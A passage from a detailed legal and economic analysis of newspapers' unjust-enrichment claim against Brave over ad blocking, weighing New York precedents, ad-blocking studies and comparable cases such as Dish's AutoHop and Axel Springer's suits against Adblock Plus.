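| Breach of contract | Yes | None |
| Unauthorized access | Yes | None, though a separate count covers getting around paywalls |
| Unjust enrichment | Not named | The ad-revenue count |

The list is shorter partly because publishers can put any plausible theory into a warning letter, while each count in a complaint has to survive a motion to dismiss. Some of the old theories would also fit Brave's current business poorly. The trademark theory, for instance, depended on Brave using newspapers' names to sell ads on their pages, and Brave's current guides for advertisers don't offer ad space there.

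An unjust enrichment claim avoids some of these problems because the newspapers don't have to prove that Brave agreed to their terms or confused their readers. It also fits how Brave now divides its revenue. Under the 2016 plan, Brave would have kept 15% of the ad money and given publishers more than half. Brave now keeps a larger share, and newspapers receive nothing automatically.

Brave could use the 2016 letter against the newspapers. In it, the Times and Tribune Publishing treated Brave's advertising plan as a copyright violation, but the newspapers now say that their claim about ads does not depend on copying. Brave could argue that this claim is the same copyright complaint relabeled, which would support an argument for preemption. The newspapers can answer that the letter was about a plan to put ads on their own pages, and that a claim over money from ads elsewhere in the browser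 raises a different question.

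## Whether Brave gained at the newspapers' expense

To win on the ad-revenue count, the newspapers must show that Brave gained something and that the gain came at their expense. Press accounts don't set out their reasoning step by step, but the count as Rijo describes it needs an argument roughly like this:

1. Brave earns money from advertising.
2. Its ad blocking attracts the people who see those ads.
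3. The same blocking deprives the newspapers of ad income.
4. Brave's gain therefore comes from the newspapers' loss.

The first three statements are probably true, at least in part, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. A heatwave can raise ice cream sales and ruin crops, but the ice cream seller doesn't gain at the farmer's expense. The newspapers are in a better position than the farmer because Brave's own software causes their loss, but they still have to connect that loss to the money Brave made.

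### What Brave gains from blocking

Brave earns money from advertising, but according to Novaknown, the newspapers' figure of more than $100 million is the whole company's revenue for last year.

It is harder to say how many people use Brave because it blocks ads. *How Does the Adoption of Ad Blockers Affect News Consumption?* (Yan, Miller and Skiera, 2020) cites surveys in which people gave three main reasons for installing ad blockers: annoying ads, slow pages and privacy concerns. Brave's blocking addresses all three. The Times itself has published evidence on slow loading. In 2015 it tested the mobile homepages of 50 news sites and found that ads and other material that blockers remove made up more than half of the data (Shiller, Waldfogel and Ryan, 2017, *Will Ad Blocking Break the Internet?*).

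Two experiments on Facebook suggest that most people mind ads less than this implies. For years, Facebook has shown no ads in the newsfeeds of a randomly chosen group of users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis et al., 2025) measured how much 53,083 people with and without ads valued Facebook, and found no significant difference. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán et al., 2026) reports a smaller experiment with 1,810 users and argues that people react more strongly to a price in money than to the number of ads.

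These findings could help either side. If people barely mind ads, blocking does less to attract users to Brave, but more of those users would have put up with the newspapers' ads in another browser. Neither experiment provides much evidence about Brave's own users, who chose a browser known for blocking ads and probably dislike ads more than the average Facebook user does.

Blocking may also increase what Brave earns from each user. *The Effect of Ad Blocking on User Engagement with the Web* compared Firefox users who had installed an ad blocker with similar users who had not. Those with a blocker spent 28% more active time in the browser and viewed 15% more pages, but they did not search more. If Brave's users behave the same way, blocking gives Brave more chances to show new-tab images and notifications, though not more chances to show search ads.

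### What blocking costs a newspaper

When Brave stops an ad from loading, the newspaper doesn't get paid for that ad. But the newspaper wouldn't necessarily have earned that money without Brave, because the reader might have blocked the ad some other way or not visited at all.

Shiller and his coauthors give the most pessimistic estimate. PageFair, a company that measured ad blocking and sold ways around it, supplied the share of visitors who blocked ads at 2,574 websites. The researchers compared those shares with changes in the sites' traffic rankings between June 2013 and April 2016. For each additional percentage point of visitors who blocked ads, a site lost about 0.67% of its traffic over the 35 months. They think the affected sites had less money to spend on content, so fewer people wanted to visit.

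At a site where 12% of visitors blocked ads, about the average, this would mean 8% less traffic. The remaining blockers would bring in no ad money, so the site would keep 88% of 92% of its original revenue, or about 81%. Shiller and his coauthors calculated this loss of nearly 20% without data on what the sites earned.

They took some care to rule out the possibility that failing sites simply had more visitors who blocked ads. In the second half of 2013, when ad blocking was fairly rare, the sites that would later have the most blocking were not declining relative to other sites, and in some tests they were gaining. The researchers also used differences in how popular ad blockers were across countries to isolate the effect, and got larger but much less precise estimates. One of the three, Johnny Ryan, worked for PageFair, which had a commercial interest in the result but no control over the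 findings.

Brave could accept the study and still argue that it is weak evidence about the Times. For the fifth of sites that started with the most traffic, Shiller and his coauthors could not distinguish the overall effect on rankings from zero. The typical site in their sample ranked around 210,000th in the world, while the Times and probably the Chicago Tribune have far larger audiences.

The likely reason is that large sites sell some of their ads directly to advertisers, at about five times the price of ads sold through exchanges, according to an industry source the researchers don't name. Suppose a newspaper has a million ad spaces a month. It sells 200,000 directly at $25 per thousand, for $5,000, and auctions the other 800,000 at $5 per thousand, for $4,000. If readers block 100,000 ads, the newspaper can still show all its directly sold ads to other readers, so it loses only 100,000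 auctioned ads, worth $500. Blocking a tenth of the ads therefore costs it less than 6% of its ad income. It would lose much more per blocked ad if blocking reduced the number of directly sold ads it could show.

Some readers would also have stayed away if they had to see ads. Forbes tested this by making some visitors choose between turning off their ad blocker and leaving, and 58% left, according to Shiller and his coauthors. If the Times's readers in Brave left at the same rate, only 42 of every 100 visits with blocked ads would have earned the paper any ad revenue without the blocking. The share could be higher, since a paying subscriber has more reason to stay than a casual visitor to Forbes. The German newspaper Bild turned away visitors with ad blockers in late 2015, and its traffic ranking worsened by about 10% over three months compared with similar sites.

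Other readers would have blocked the ads in any browser. In the data that Yan and colleagues used, 24% of a news site's registered users blocked ads in 2015. By one industry estimate, almost half of internet users had used an ad blocker in a given month by 2020. If 60 of every 100 Times readers who use Brave would otherwise have run a free ad-blocking extension in Chrome, the Times would have earned nothing from showing ads to those 60 even without Brave. The Times's best example of lost revenue is a reader who blocks ads only because Brave does so by default.

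The newspapers could reply that someone who takes money from an unlocked car can't keep it just because the next passer-by would have taken it. That reply works if the ad income already belonged to the newspapers in some sense. But if they only hoped to earn it, what the reader would have done without Brave matters a great deal.

### Readers who block ads read more

Ad blocking may even benefit a newspaper in some ways. Yan and colleagues followed 79,856 registered users of a major European newspaper's website for 16 weeks in 2015. They matched users who started blocking ads with users of similar age, income and reading habits who didn't, and compared how the two groups' reading changed. Those who started blocking ads read about 43% more articles in the first week or so, and about 22% more over five weeks. Most of the increase came from additional visits, and it was larger among people who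 had previously visited less often.

The additional reading earned the newspaper nothing from ads, because the blocker removed those too, but it might have helped sell subscriptions. A year and a half after the newspaper introduced a paywall, people who used ad blockers subscribed at a rate about 30% higher than people who didn't. That doesn't prove that blocking sold any subscriptions, since people who install ad blockers may differ from other readers in other ways.

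Brave could cite this finding against the Times, which had more than 13 million paying subscribers in June 2026, according to Rijo. But Brave would need evidence that its own users subscribe because it blocks ads, which the study can't provide. The newspaper in the study showed fewer ads than its competitors. The researchers could not see what people read on other sites, so some of the additional articles may have replaced reading elsewhere.

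These studies cover websites' traffic and people's reading, but not the income of Brave or any other company that makes an ad blocker. The data on websites end in 2016, three years before Brave launched its notifications, and mostly concern people who chose to install a blocker. Even if every estimate is right, the newspapers would still need other evidence that Brave gained from their loss.

### Whether the loss became Brave's gain

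If Brave stopped blocking ads on the four newspapers' sites and changed nothing else, the newspapers would earn more, but Brave's ad revenue would probably stay almost the same. Few people would leave the browser over four websites, and those who stayed would see as many new-tab images as before. If Brave stopped blocking ads everywhere, it might lose many users. Its gain therefore seems to depend on blocking ads across the web, and blocking them on any one newspaper's site seems to add very little.

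The newspapers can reasonably answer that Brave could make the same argument to every website. Its gain would then come at nobody's expense, even though the websites together made the blocking worth having. A court that accepted this answer would still have to decide what share of the gain belonged to each newspaper.

The link between Brave's gain and the newspapers' loss would be stronger if advertisers moved their spending from the newspapers to Brave. An advertiser that can't reach a Times reader on the Times's site might buy a notification to reach her in Brave. Records of advertisers doing this, or sales material that promised them access to people who block ads elsewhere, would help the newspapers.

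Four comparisons help to separate Brave's gain from the newspapers' loss:

| Case | Does the maker gain? | Is the gain at the newspapers' expense? |
|---|---|---|
| A free blocker that sells nothing | No | No, although the newspapers lose ad income |
| A blocker that charges companies to let their ads through | Yes | Yes, if a newspaper pays; less clearly if others do |
| A browser that sells new-tab ads but blocks nothing | Yes | No |
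| A Brave user who has turned Brave's ads off | No ad money from this user | No, although the newspapers lose ad income |

A free ad blocker can cost the newspapers as much as Brave does, since it may use the same filter lists. But however large their loss, they can recover nothing from its maker for unjust enrichment, because the maker has no revenue to hand over.

The claim best fits an ad blocker that charges companies to let their ads through, as the maker of Adblock Plus does with some large companies. If a newspaper pays such a fee, the blocker takes money directly from the newspaper, and can do so only because it can cut off the newspaper's ad income. But the newspaper might then have trouble claiming unjust enrichment, which applies where the two sides have no actual agreement, because a newspaper that pays the fee has probably signed one. If only other companies pay, the newspaper's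 position is closer to that of the four papers suing Brave.

A browser that blocked no ads could still earn money from new-tab ads, as Brave does. It may compete with newspapers for advertisers' budgets, but competition alone doesn't satisfy the second element. The newspapers therefore need to show that Brave earned more from its own ads because it blocked theirs.

Brave earns no ad money from a user who has turned off the new-tab images, hasn't joined Rewards and uses another company's search engine, but the newspapers still lose ad income from that user. Brave may benefit in other ways, such as by reporting a larger user count to investors, but the newspapers are asking for ad revenue. If many Brave users have similar settings, much of the newspapers' loss has no matching gain in Brave's ad revenue.

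Both elements can be met only for users who see Brave's ads and whose browser also blocks the newspapers' ads. Even then, Brave can argue, by comparison with the browser that blocks nothing, that it would have earned the same from each user if the newspapers' ads had loaded. The newspapers' best response is that those users would not have been using Brave without the blocking.

### What New York courts count as the plaintiff's expense

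New York's leading cases involve more direct connections than this one does. Judge Graffeo and the dissenting chief judge discuss several of them in *Georgia Malone & Co., Inc. v Rieder* (2012). In *Mandarin*, the buyer paid $11.3 million for a painting, and $8.8 million of that went to the defendant, who had appraised the work without revealing an ownership interest in it. In *Bradkin v. Leverton* (1970), the defendant used business contacts that the plaintiff had provided, without paying for them. In *Simonds v. Simonds* (1978), a man's first wife recovered part of his life insurance from his second wife.

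The plaintiffs in these cases had paid money, done work or held a claim to the particular money the defendant received. The newspapers never paid Brave, and they had no claim to what an advertiser spent on a new-tab image. They did do work, by producing the articles that people read in Brave's browser. But the more they argue that Brave profited from their articles, the more the ad-revenue count resembles a copyright claim, which they are trying to avoid.

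### How close the two sides must be

The plaintiff must also have a close enough relationship with the defendant. The Court of Appeals applied this limit in *Sperry v Crompton Corp* (2007). Paul Sperry, who had bought tires, sued several chemical companies for unjust enrichment, among other claims. He alleged that they had fixed the price of chemicals used to process rubber, and that the tire makers had passed the higher cost on to customers like him.

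The court held that Sperry didn't need a direct contractual relationship ("privity") with the chemical companies. But it dismissed the claim because the connection between a tire buyer and a maker of rubber chemicals was "simply too attenuated". It added that he could not use unjust enrichment to avoid limits the legislature had placed on antitrust claims.

Brave can argue that the newspapers' connection is even weaker. Sperry could at least describe how his money reached the chemical companies through the tire makers, but no money goes from the newspapers to Brave. The newspapers can answer that independent tire makers stood between Sperry and the companies he sued, while Brave's software acts on the newspapers' own pages. Brave would say that the reader is an intermediary too, because she chose the browser and can turn the blocking off, though that argument is weaker for readers who never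 changed the default settings.

*Georgia Malone* is a harder precedent for the newspapers. Malone, a real estate firm, prepared reports for a developer that was considering buying apartment buildings in Manhattan. The developer withdrew and refused to pay Malone's $875,000 commission. According to Malone, the people behind the developer then sold the reports for $150,000 to Rosewood, a rival broker. Rosewood found another buyer and earned a $500,000 commission.

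Malone sued Rosewood for unjust enrichment and lost by five votes to two. Graffeo wrote that the firms "simply had no dealings with each other". Rosewood may have known that Malone had prepared the reports, but that was not enough. The majority worried that businesses would otherwise have to investigate their trading partners' relationships with other companies.

Like Rosewood, Brave allegedly profited from a company's work without paying it, and knew whose work it was. If that wasn't enough for Malone, the newspapers may struggle to explain why it should be enough for them. They can point to three differences:

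- Rosewood paid $150,000 for the reports, while Brave pays nobody for the ad income that newspapers lose.
- Malone had not alleged that Rosewood knew the developer had left it unpaid. Brave knows that newspapers earn nothing from the ads it blocks, and 17 publishers complained to it about its advertising plans in 2016.
- Malone could still pursue the developer. The newspapers have no obvious alternative, since they would hardly sue their own readers.

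These differences make Brave look less like an innocent buyer, but they don't amount to dealings between Brave and the newspapers. The 2016 letters were direct contact, though they concerned a plan that Brave apparently never carried out. A court would also hesitate to find a relationship based on a warning letter, because any plaintiff could then create one by writing to the defendant before suing. If one of the four newspapers had signed up to receive tokens from Brave's users, it would have a better argument, but Brave could reply that the terms of that programme governed their relationship.

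The dissenters in *Georgia Malone* would have let the claim proceed. Chief Judge Lippman argued that requiring the parties to have dealt with each other came too close to requiring privity, which the court had said was unnecessary. He thought it was enough that Rosewood knew it was profiting from a competitor's work. The newspapers would have a stronger claim under that test, but a federal court applying New York law has to follow the majority.

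In 2014, a New York appeals court let an unjust-enrichment claim go ahead in *Philips Intl. Invs., LLC v Pektor*. Justice Acosta wrote that *Georgia Malone* had merely clarified existing law. According to the New York Appellate Digest's summary of the ruling, a plaintiff doesn't have to allege that the defendant asked for the benefit. That helps the newspapers somewhat, because Brave never asked them for anything.

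But the same court said the relationship must be one that "could have caused reliance or inducement", meaning that something about it could have led the plaintiff to act as it did. Lippman had dismissed similar wording in *Mandarin* as an illustration and not part of the test. If the wording does apply, the newspapers have a problem, because they would have published the same articles if Brave had never existed. They might say that they send each article from their servers expecting the browser to load the ads with it. However, that expectation is about browsers in general and doesn't come from anything Brave told them.

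The same appeals court applied the wording again in *Schroeder v. Pinterest*, upholding the dismissal of an unjust-enrichment claim because the plaintiffs had given no facts showing a relationship with the defendant (Commercial Division Blog, 2015). Under a later ruling, plaintiffs can instead allege that the defendant knew of the wrongdoing behind its gain (Commercial Division Blog, 2022). To do so, the newspapers would first have to explain what was wrongful about the blocking.

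Brave can argue in a motion to dismiss that it had no relationship with the newspapers, before anyone examines its accounts or asks its users why they chose the browser. The judge would assume that blocking attracts users and costs the newspapers money, then decide whether the claim can proceed without any dealings between the two sides. Brave has the stronger argument on the wording of *Georgia Malone*. *Simonds* is the newspapers' best answer, because the first wife won without having dealt with the second. But she had a claim to the insurance money itself, and the newspapers would need to show a comparable claim to Brave's ad revenue.

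## Whether it would be unjust for Brave to keep the money

Even if the newspapers proved that Brave earned advertising money at their expense, they would still lose unless the court agreed that letting Brave keep it would be "against equity and good conscience". New York's courts have interpreted that phrase more narrowly than its wording suggests.

### What "equity and good conscience" means

*Paramount Film Distributing Corp. v. State of New York* (1972) was a dispute over fees that a film distributor had paid under the state's censorship law. The Court of Appeals said a court should consider whether the plaintiff handed over the benefit by mistake, whether the defendant still has it or has since changed its position, and whether the defendant did anything wrongful or fraudulent.

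The newspapers have a weak case on most of this list. Nobody paid Brave by mistake, because its advertisers wanted the ads they bought. Brave has passed some of the money on to its users, so it can claim a change of position for that part, but not for the share it kept. The remaining factor is wrongful conduct, and to show it the newspapers would have to explain what was wrong with the blocking.

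*Corsello v. Verizon New York* (2012) makes unjust enrichment harder for the newspapers to prove. Verizon had attached boxes to apartment buildings and used them to serve customers in other buildings too, without paying the owners. The Court of Appeals let the owners pursue a claim that Verizon had taken their property, but dismissed their unjust-enrichment claim, saying that unjust enrichment is "not a catchall cause of action to be used when others fail". The owners could sue for any recognised wrong Verizon had committed, but they couldn't use unjust enrichment to make up for the lack of one.

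Brave can argue that the newspapers are in the same position. If blocking ads unlawfully interferes with their contracts with advertisers, they should have sued for interference, and if it doesn't, it's unclear why Brave's profits are unjust. The newspapers can reply that *Corsello* allows claims like theirs in unusual cases, where the defendant has broken no contract and committed no tort (a civil wrong such as trespass) but still owes the plaintiff something in fairness. None of their other four counts is about ads, so the ad-revenue count doesn't duplicate them. But they still have to persuade a judge that theirs is one of those cases. The court's typical example was a defendant who receives money it isn't entitled to, whereas Brave delivered the ads that its advertisers paid for.

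### The newspapers' case

The newspapers pay for the reporting, and ads cover part of the cost. Brave's browser removes those ads, and Brave sells advertising shown to the same readers. The newspapers argue that Brave profits from their journalism without paying for it and may cut into their subscription, advertising and licensing income (Katz, 2026, *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims*). That argument is mainly about selling articles to AI companies, but it applies easily to ads too. The three smaller papers write in their complaint, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, that "publishers have received nothing".

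In a 2016 letter quoted in Motherboard's *Newspaper Publishers Fire Off a Cease and Desist Letter to Ad-Blocking Browser*, publishers accused Brave of seeking to profit from the web's content "without investing a penny in creating" it. That June, Mark Thompson, then chief executive of the Times, said that nobody who refuses to contribute to high-quality journalism has a right to consume it.

This reasoning works best for a reader who pays nothing. She gets the article, the newspaper gets no money, and Brave may earn something from a new-tab image. It works less well for a Times subscriber, who has already paid. Brave could fairly ask why a subscriber owes the paper her attention as well. The Times might answer that its subscription price assumes subscribers also see ads, and that it would have to charge more if they didn't.

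Brave blocks ads by default, which also helps the newspapers' case. Someone who installs an ad blocker has made a decision about ads, but a person who picked Brave for its speed or to earn tokens may not have thought about newspapers' income at all.

### Brave's likely case

Brave has not said how it will defend the ad-revenue count, so its likely arguments have to be inferred from its 2016 statements and from what others say in defence of ad blockers.

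In a statement that Poynter (2016) quoted, Brave called the browser a "user agent" that can "block, rearrange, mash-up" content from any source. If the browser works for the reader, the decision to block an ad is hers. She never promised to look at it, just as a television viewer never promised to stay in the room during the commercials. No general rule of American law requires her to load an ad, so Brave could say that it only helps her do what she is free to do.

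Brave could add that blocking ads protects people. In its reply to the newspapers, Brave (2016) claimed that its system "actually repairs the damage" that publishers had let advertising companies do to their own brands. Others also recommend ad blockers for security. Zack Whittaker, a security reporter at TechCrunch, recommends them alongside password managers and two-factor login. *Why ad blockers are a top security and privacy defense for everyone* (Whittaker, 2025) describes them as a defence against hacks, scams and surveillance. The FBI also recommended ad blockers in 2022, after criminals had bought search ads that impersonated real companies.

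Some people block ads for privacy, but the five most common reasons in a Global Web Index survey, as listed by MarTech, were all about annoyance, clutter or slow loading. Brave doesn't need its users to have noble reasons, but the newspapers could use such surveys to argue that most ad blocking has little to do with safety. The danger of other companies' ads is also a reason only to block them, and doesn't explain why Brave should earn money from the people it protects.

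Brave can also point out that publishers are free to turn its users away. Ingram's *The New York Times Is Preparing to Step Up Its War* (2016) reported that the Times was considering tougher measures against ad blockers. Legal Insurrection's *Newspaper Industry Files Federal Suit Against Ad-blocking Industry*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the Times, The Wall Street Journal and the Post had all tried messages asking readers to turn off their blockers or consider subscribing. A newspaper that detects a blocker and sends the article anyway has arguably decided that the visit is worth having without the ads.

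One problem with this argument is that a newspaper can lose many readers by turning away those who block ads. When Forbes made visitors choose between turning off their ad blockers and leaving, more than half left. A newspaper that tolerates blocking to avoid losing those readers hasn't really agreed to it. But it does seem to get something from their visits, or it would have no reason to mind them leaving.

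Brave uses filter lists from uBlock Origin, which include rules that defeat many of the scripts websites use to detect ad blockers. If a newspaper tries to turn Brave's users away and the browser hides the blocking, Brave can hardly argue that the newspaper chose to let them in. The newspapers would need to show that this happened on their own sites, which should be easy to test.

Privacy campaigners and advertisers in Europe have disagreed about whether websites may check for ad blockers without permission. The privacy campaigner Alexander Hanff argued that a website needs a visitor's consent before it checks, Nieman Lab reported. The advertising trade group IAB Europe rejected this as a "very extreme interpretation" of the law. The dispute matters little to a case in New York, except that a newspaper with many European readers might have had a legal reason to be cautious about checking.

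### Whether selling ads makes the blocking unfair

Suppose a concert is free and the organiser pays the musicians from bar sales. A vendor who sells beer outside is just a competitor. If he also hands out maps of the grounds that leave out the bar, the organiser has more to complain about. That complaint may be weaker if the audience asked for maps without the bar.

The newspapers' argument depends on treating Brave's ad blocking and its ad sales as one business. Brave would rather treat them separately. If it can lawfully block ads and lawfully sell them, it isn't obvious that doing both is unjust.

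The newspapers can answer that unjust enrichment doesn't require an unlawful act. For example, someone can be unjustly enriched when a bank pays them by mistake. The newspapers would still have to explain why blocking ads is less fair when Brave also sells them, and the answer depends partly on the type of ad.

Notification ads look the worst for Brave, because they can appear over an article and reflect what readers have read before. But readers opted in to them, which they didn't have to do for new-tab images. So the ads closest to the newspapers' work are the ones readers most clearly agreed to see. A judge might also think it self-serving that Brave doesn't block its own search ads by default, although it doesn't block Google's either.

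Brave's past promises could help either side. In 2016, Brave promised "better, fewer, and privacy-preserving ads" and a share of the revenue for publishers, so keeping their share now makes it look greedier. But the publishers refused the offer, and Brave can say that the Times is suing for a share it turned down in 2016.

That reply is limited because the plan would have put ads on the newspapers' own pages, and refusing to share in one business doesn't mean giving up any claim to another. But a court that decides by "good conscience" can consider the parties' history, and Brave would probably bring it up.

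### Whether the newspapers' terms of service rule out the claim

New York courts normally reject an unjust-enrichment claim if a valid contract covers the same subject. In the leading case, *Clark-Fitzpatrick v. Long Island Rail Road* (1987), a construction contractor sued the railroad that had hired it. The Court of Appeals reasoned that unjust enrichment creates an obligation where the parties haven't agreed on one. If they have, the court should enforce their agreement. Otherwise, a plaintiff could ignore the contract whenever the defendant gained more than the plaintiff lost.

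Newspapers' websites have terms of service, and in the 2016 letter the publishers accused Brave of violating them. The rule in *Clark-Fitzpatrick* may be one reason the newspapers don't make that accusation now. If the terms bind Brave and cover ad blocking, the newspapers have a contract claim and probably no unjust-enrichment claim. The rule gives Brave little help if the terms don't bind it or don't mention the display of ads.

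The newspapers' terms may bind Brave. Its employees must have visited the newspapers' sites, and the newspapers accuse it of sending a crawler there too. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the federal appeals court for New York held that a company that queried a website's database every day, knowing the site's terms, had accepted them by continuing to query it. So Brave could have accepted some terms through its crawler, but terms it accepted while indexing articles wouldn't necessarily govern what its browser does on a reader's laptop.

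Brave also has a tactical reason not to insist that the newspapers' terms govern ad blocking, since doing so would invite them to add a claim for breach. Contracts have already come up in its dispute with News Corp. In *Brave's Complaint for Declaratory Judgment of Non-Infringement* (2025), the company asked a federal court in California to declare that it had breached no contract. According to the case tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the two sides agreed to drop that case in 2025 and Brave filed it again in May 2026. That dispute is about indexing, and News Corp's terms may differ from the Times's. Brave could also deny a breach without denying that a contract exists. Even so, its lawyers will probably be careful about what they say in New York.

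Brave could rely instead on the terms between a newspaper and its reader. Some New York courts have applied the rule to protect a defendant who never signed the contract, as an appeals court did in *Bellino Schwartz Padob Advertising v. Solaris Marketing Group* (1995), where an advertising agency already had a contract covering the work. On that view, if the Times has an agreement with its readers about how they may use the site, it should enforce that agreement against them rather than sue Brave. The newspapers would answer that the agreement covers what readers owe the Times, not what Brave may earn from advertisers.

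If the newspapers' terms forbid ad blocking, quoting them could help the newspapers, because Brave looks worse if it helps readers break a promise than if it helps them do something they are free to do. But the more the newspapers rely on the terms, the stronger the argument that a contract already covers the subject. Federal procedure lets plaintiffs make alternative claims, so the newspapers could plead both breach of contract and unjust enrichment while the parties dispute whether the contract applies. That argument looks like a secondary defence, but it would become a serious one if the terms dealt specifically with ad blocking and the court found that Brave had accepted them.

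### Pop-up ads on other companies' websites

American publishers have rarely sued makers of ad blockers. After the newspapers' trade association sent its 2016 letter, AdExchanger reported that this was the closest anyone had come to suing one. The most similar disputes involve other kinds of software.

The Times has sued over unwanted ads before. In the early 2000s, the Gator Corporation offered a free program that filled in web forms and remembered passwords, but also tracked which sites people visited and displayed pop-up ads over those sites. In 2002, The Washington Post's online company, the Times, Dow Jones and other publishers sued Gator in Virginia for trademark and copyright infringement, among other claims. In *Washingtonpost.Newsweek Interactive v. Gator*, the judge ordered Gator to stop showing ads over the publishers' sites while the case continued. The two sides settled in 2003.

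Gator's ads resembled Brave's notifications in that a reader installed free software, and the software's owner sold ads that appeared while she was on a newspaper's site. But the order was preliminary, the judge gave little explanation for it, and the case settled before any court decided whether the publishers were right. Gator's pop-ups also appeared on top of the page without removing the newspapers' ads, and the publishers objected that readers might think the newspapers had approved the pop-ups. A Brave notification looks like a message from the computer, so that confusion is less likely.

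Three years later, a similar case had the opposite result. WhenU's software, which also came with free downloads, matched the address of the site a person was visiting to a product category and displayed a pop-up ad from that category. Visitors to the contact lens seller 1-800 Contacts therefore saw ads for its competitors. 1-800 Contacts sued WhenU for trademark and copyright infringement. In *1-800 Contacts v. WhenU.com* (2005), the federal appeals court for New York threw out the trademark claims because WhenU hadn't used the company's trademark in the way the law requires. The judges compared the pop-ups to a drugstore placing its own brand beside a famous one on the shelf.

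That comparison helps Brave by suggesting that a business may sell ads shown to people because they are looking at someone else's product. The decision comes from the appeals court whose rulings bind the Manhattan judge on federal law, but it is about trademarks, and the same court read it more narrowly in *Rescuecom v. Google* (2009). WhenU also didn't block anything. To match Brave's conduct, the drugstore would have to put its own brand on the shelf and cover up the famous one, at least for customers who had asked it to.

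### Skipping television ads

The best American comparison for the blocking itself is probably the Hopper, a digital recorder that Dish Network supplied to its satellite television customers. One feature recorded the main networks' entire evening schedules. Another, called AutoHop, let viewers skip every commercial break in those recordings, usually starting the next day. Dish's staff marked where the breaks began and ended, and the viewer turned the skipping on.

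Fox sued for copyright infringement and breach of contract. In *Fox Broadcasting v. Dish Network* (2013), the Ninth Circuit refused to stop Dish from offering the features while the case went on. It held that the viewers, not Dish, made the recordings, and that recording a programme to watch later was probably fair use. Skipping the commercials didn't infringe Fox's copyright, because Fox didn't own the copyright in them. The companies settled in 2016, and Dish agreed to keep AutoHop off Fox's programmes for the first seven days after they aired.

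The ruling supports Brave's argument that the audience decides whether to see ads. The court also didn't consider the threat that ad skipping posed to a business model enough reason to protect it. Like Fox, newspapers generally don't own the ads that pay for their work.

But Fox had no unjust-enrichment claim before the Ninth Circuit, so the judges never considered whether Dish should give up any profits. Dish also had a contract with Fox and paid to carry its channel, while Brave pays the newspapers nothing. Dish made money from subscriptions and didn't use AutoHop to replace the skipped commercials with its own, whereas Brave does sell ads. Brave also blocks ads by default, while AutoHop's users had to choose to skip the commercials. We can't infer much about the law from the settlement either, because Fox and Dish needed each other and had plenty of other things to negotiate about.

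### Adblock Plus in Germany

Axel Springer, the German publisher of Bild and Die Welt, has spent about a decade suing Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus. Eyeo lets ads through if they meet its standards for being unobtrusive, and typically charges large companies 30% of the extra revenue. Springer argued that the blocking and the fees were unfair competition.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for Eyeo in April 2018. Its reasons cover much of the ground that the New York court would have to consider:

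- Internet users decide for themselves to use the ad blocker, so Eyeo wasn't the one keeping Springer's ads from them.
- Eyeo didn't break through any technical protection on Springer's sites.
- Springer could defend itself, for example by shutting out visitors who wouldn't turn off the blocker. The court thought this reasonable even in view of the freedom of the press.
- Eyeo wasn't trying to drive Springer out of business. It earned money when ads appeared on publishers' sites, so it needed those sites to work.

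Brave would make the first and third arguments, about readers' choice and publishers' ability to turn people away. The second is more doubtful for Brave if its filter lists defeat the newspapers' detection scripts. The fourth doesn't fit Brave at all, because Eyeo earned nothing unless some ads on publishers' pages got through, while Brave can sell a new-tab image even if a newspaper shows no ads. Brave still needs websites worth visiting, but it depends less directly on their advertising income.

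The ruling has no authority in New York, and German competition law concerns whether a company used unfair methods against a rival, not whether it should return a gain. The court's reasoning is still the most detailed any high court has given on whether ad blocking is fair to publishers.

Springer then sued under copyright law, claiming that Adblock Plus "changed the programming code of websites", according to TorrentFreak's *Ad Blocking Infringes Copyright?*. When a browser opens a page, it builds a working version in the computer's memory, and an ad blocker affects that version. Springer argued that the page's code was a computer program and that Eyeo was altering it without permission, but two courts in Hamburg disagreed.

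On July 31, 2025, the Federal Court of Justice set aside part of the Hamburg ruling and sent the case back for the lower court to examine more closely which parts of a page count as a protected program and whether the ad blocker changes them. It didn't hold that ad blocking infringes copyright, although some headlines gave that impression. Even if Springer finally won, the four newspapers would have difficulty relying on the decision, because an argument about protected code is a copyright argument.

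### Shopping extensions and sales commissions

The lawsuits over Honey and Capital One Shopping come closest to the legal theory in the ad-revenue count. Honey, which PayPal owns, and Capital One Shopping are free browser extensions that look for discount codes when someone is about to pay online.

Many bloggers and video makers earn commissions by recommending products. Suppose a reviewer posts a link to a $100 pair of headphones and the shop pays a 5% commission. When a viewer follows the link, her browser stores a tag that identifies the reviewer. Shops usually pay whoever supplied the last tag before the purchase. The reviewers allege that when the viewer clicks on the extension at the checkout, it replaces their tag with one from its owner, PayPal or Capital One, which then gets the $5 instead.

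In June 2025, a federal judge in Virginia let an unjust-enrichment claim against Capital One go forward. In November 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed the complaint against PayPal because the plaintiffs hadn't adequately shown that its Honey extension had cost them commissions they were owed. She allowed them to revise the complaint. Neither judge decided whether the companies' extensions took the commissions or whether the companies would have to pay.

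The newspapers will probably cite the Capital One ruling, which shows that a claim of this kind can survive a motion to dismiss even though the money came from a third party and the plaintiff had no contract with the defendant. But a reviewer in that case can point to a specific sale and a commission on it that was paid to someone else. In Brave's case, the advertiser whose ad the browser blocked usually pays nobody, and a different advertiser pays Brave for a different ad.

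If Brave had carried out its 2016 plan, the comparison would have been much better, because Brave would have filled the same space for the same visit. For the ads Brave sells now, the PayPal ruling suggests that a judge may expect newspapers to show which ad sales they lost, just as reviewers were expected to show which commissions they lost. The two cases also rest on the laws of other states, not all of which require a close enough relationship between the two sides, as New York law does.

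### What the claim could mean for other ad blockers

A blogger who posts as Patrick (2026) objects to the newspapers' claim about ads, but not to their complaint about scraping. He thinks the ad claim targets "who gets paid for blocking" and "reaches way past Brave". He also recalls Brave's warning in 2016 that the publishers had started a war on all ad blockers.

The newspapers could reply that the ad-revenue count, as Rijo describes it, is about a company that also sells ads, so it wouldn't apply to someone who gives away a blocker and sells no ads. That would protect many volunteers, including those who write the filter lists.

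The reply is less comforting for companies, because many of them block at least some ads and earn money from their users.

| Product | What it blocks | How its maker earns money from it | Could the newspapers' reasoning reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| uBlock Origin | Ads and trackers | It doesn't | No |
| AdGuard | Ads and trackers | Sells paid versions | Only if profiting from blocking is enough |
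| Adblock Plus | Ads that don't meet its standards | Charges large companies to let ads through | Possibly |
| DuckDuckGo's browser | Trackers, and many ads along with them | Search ads | Yes |
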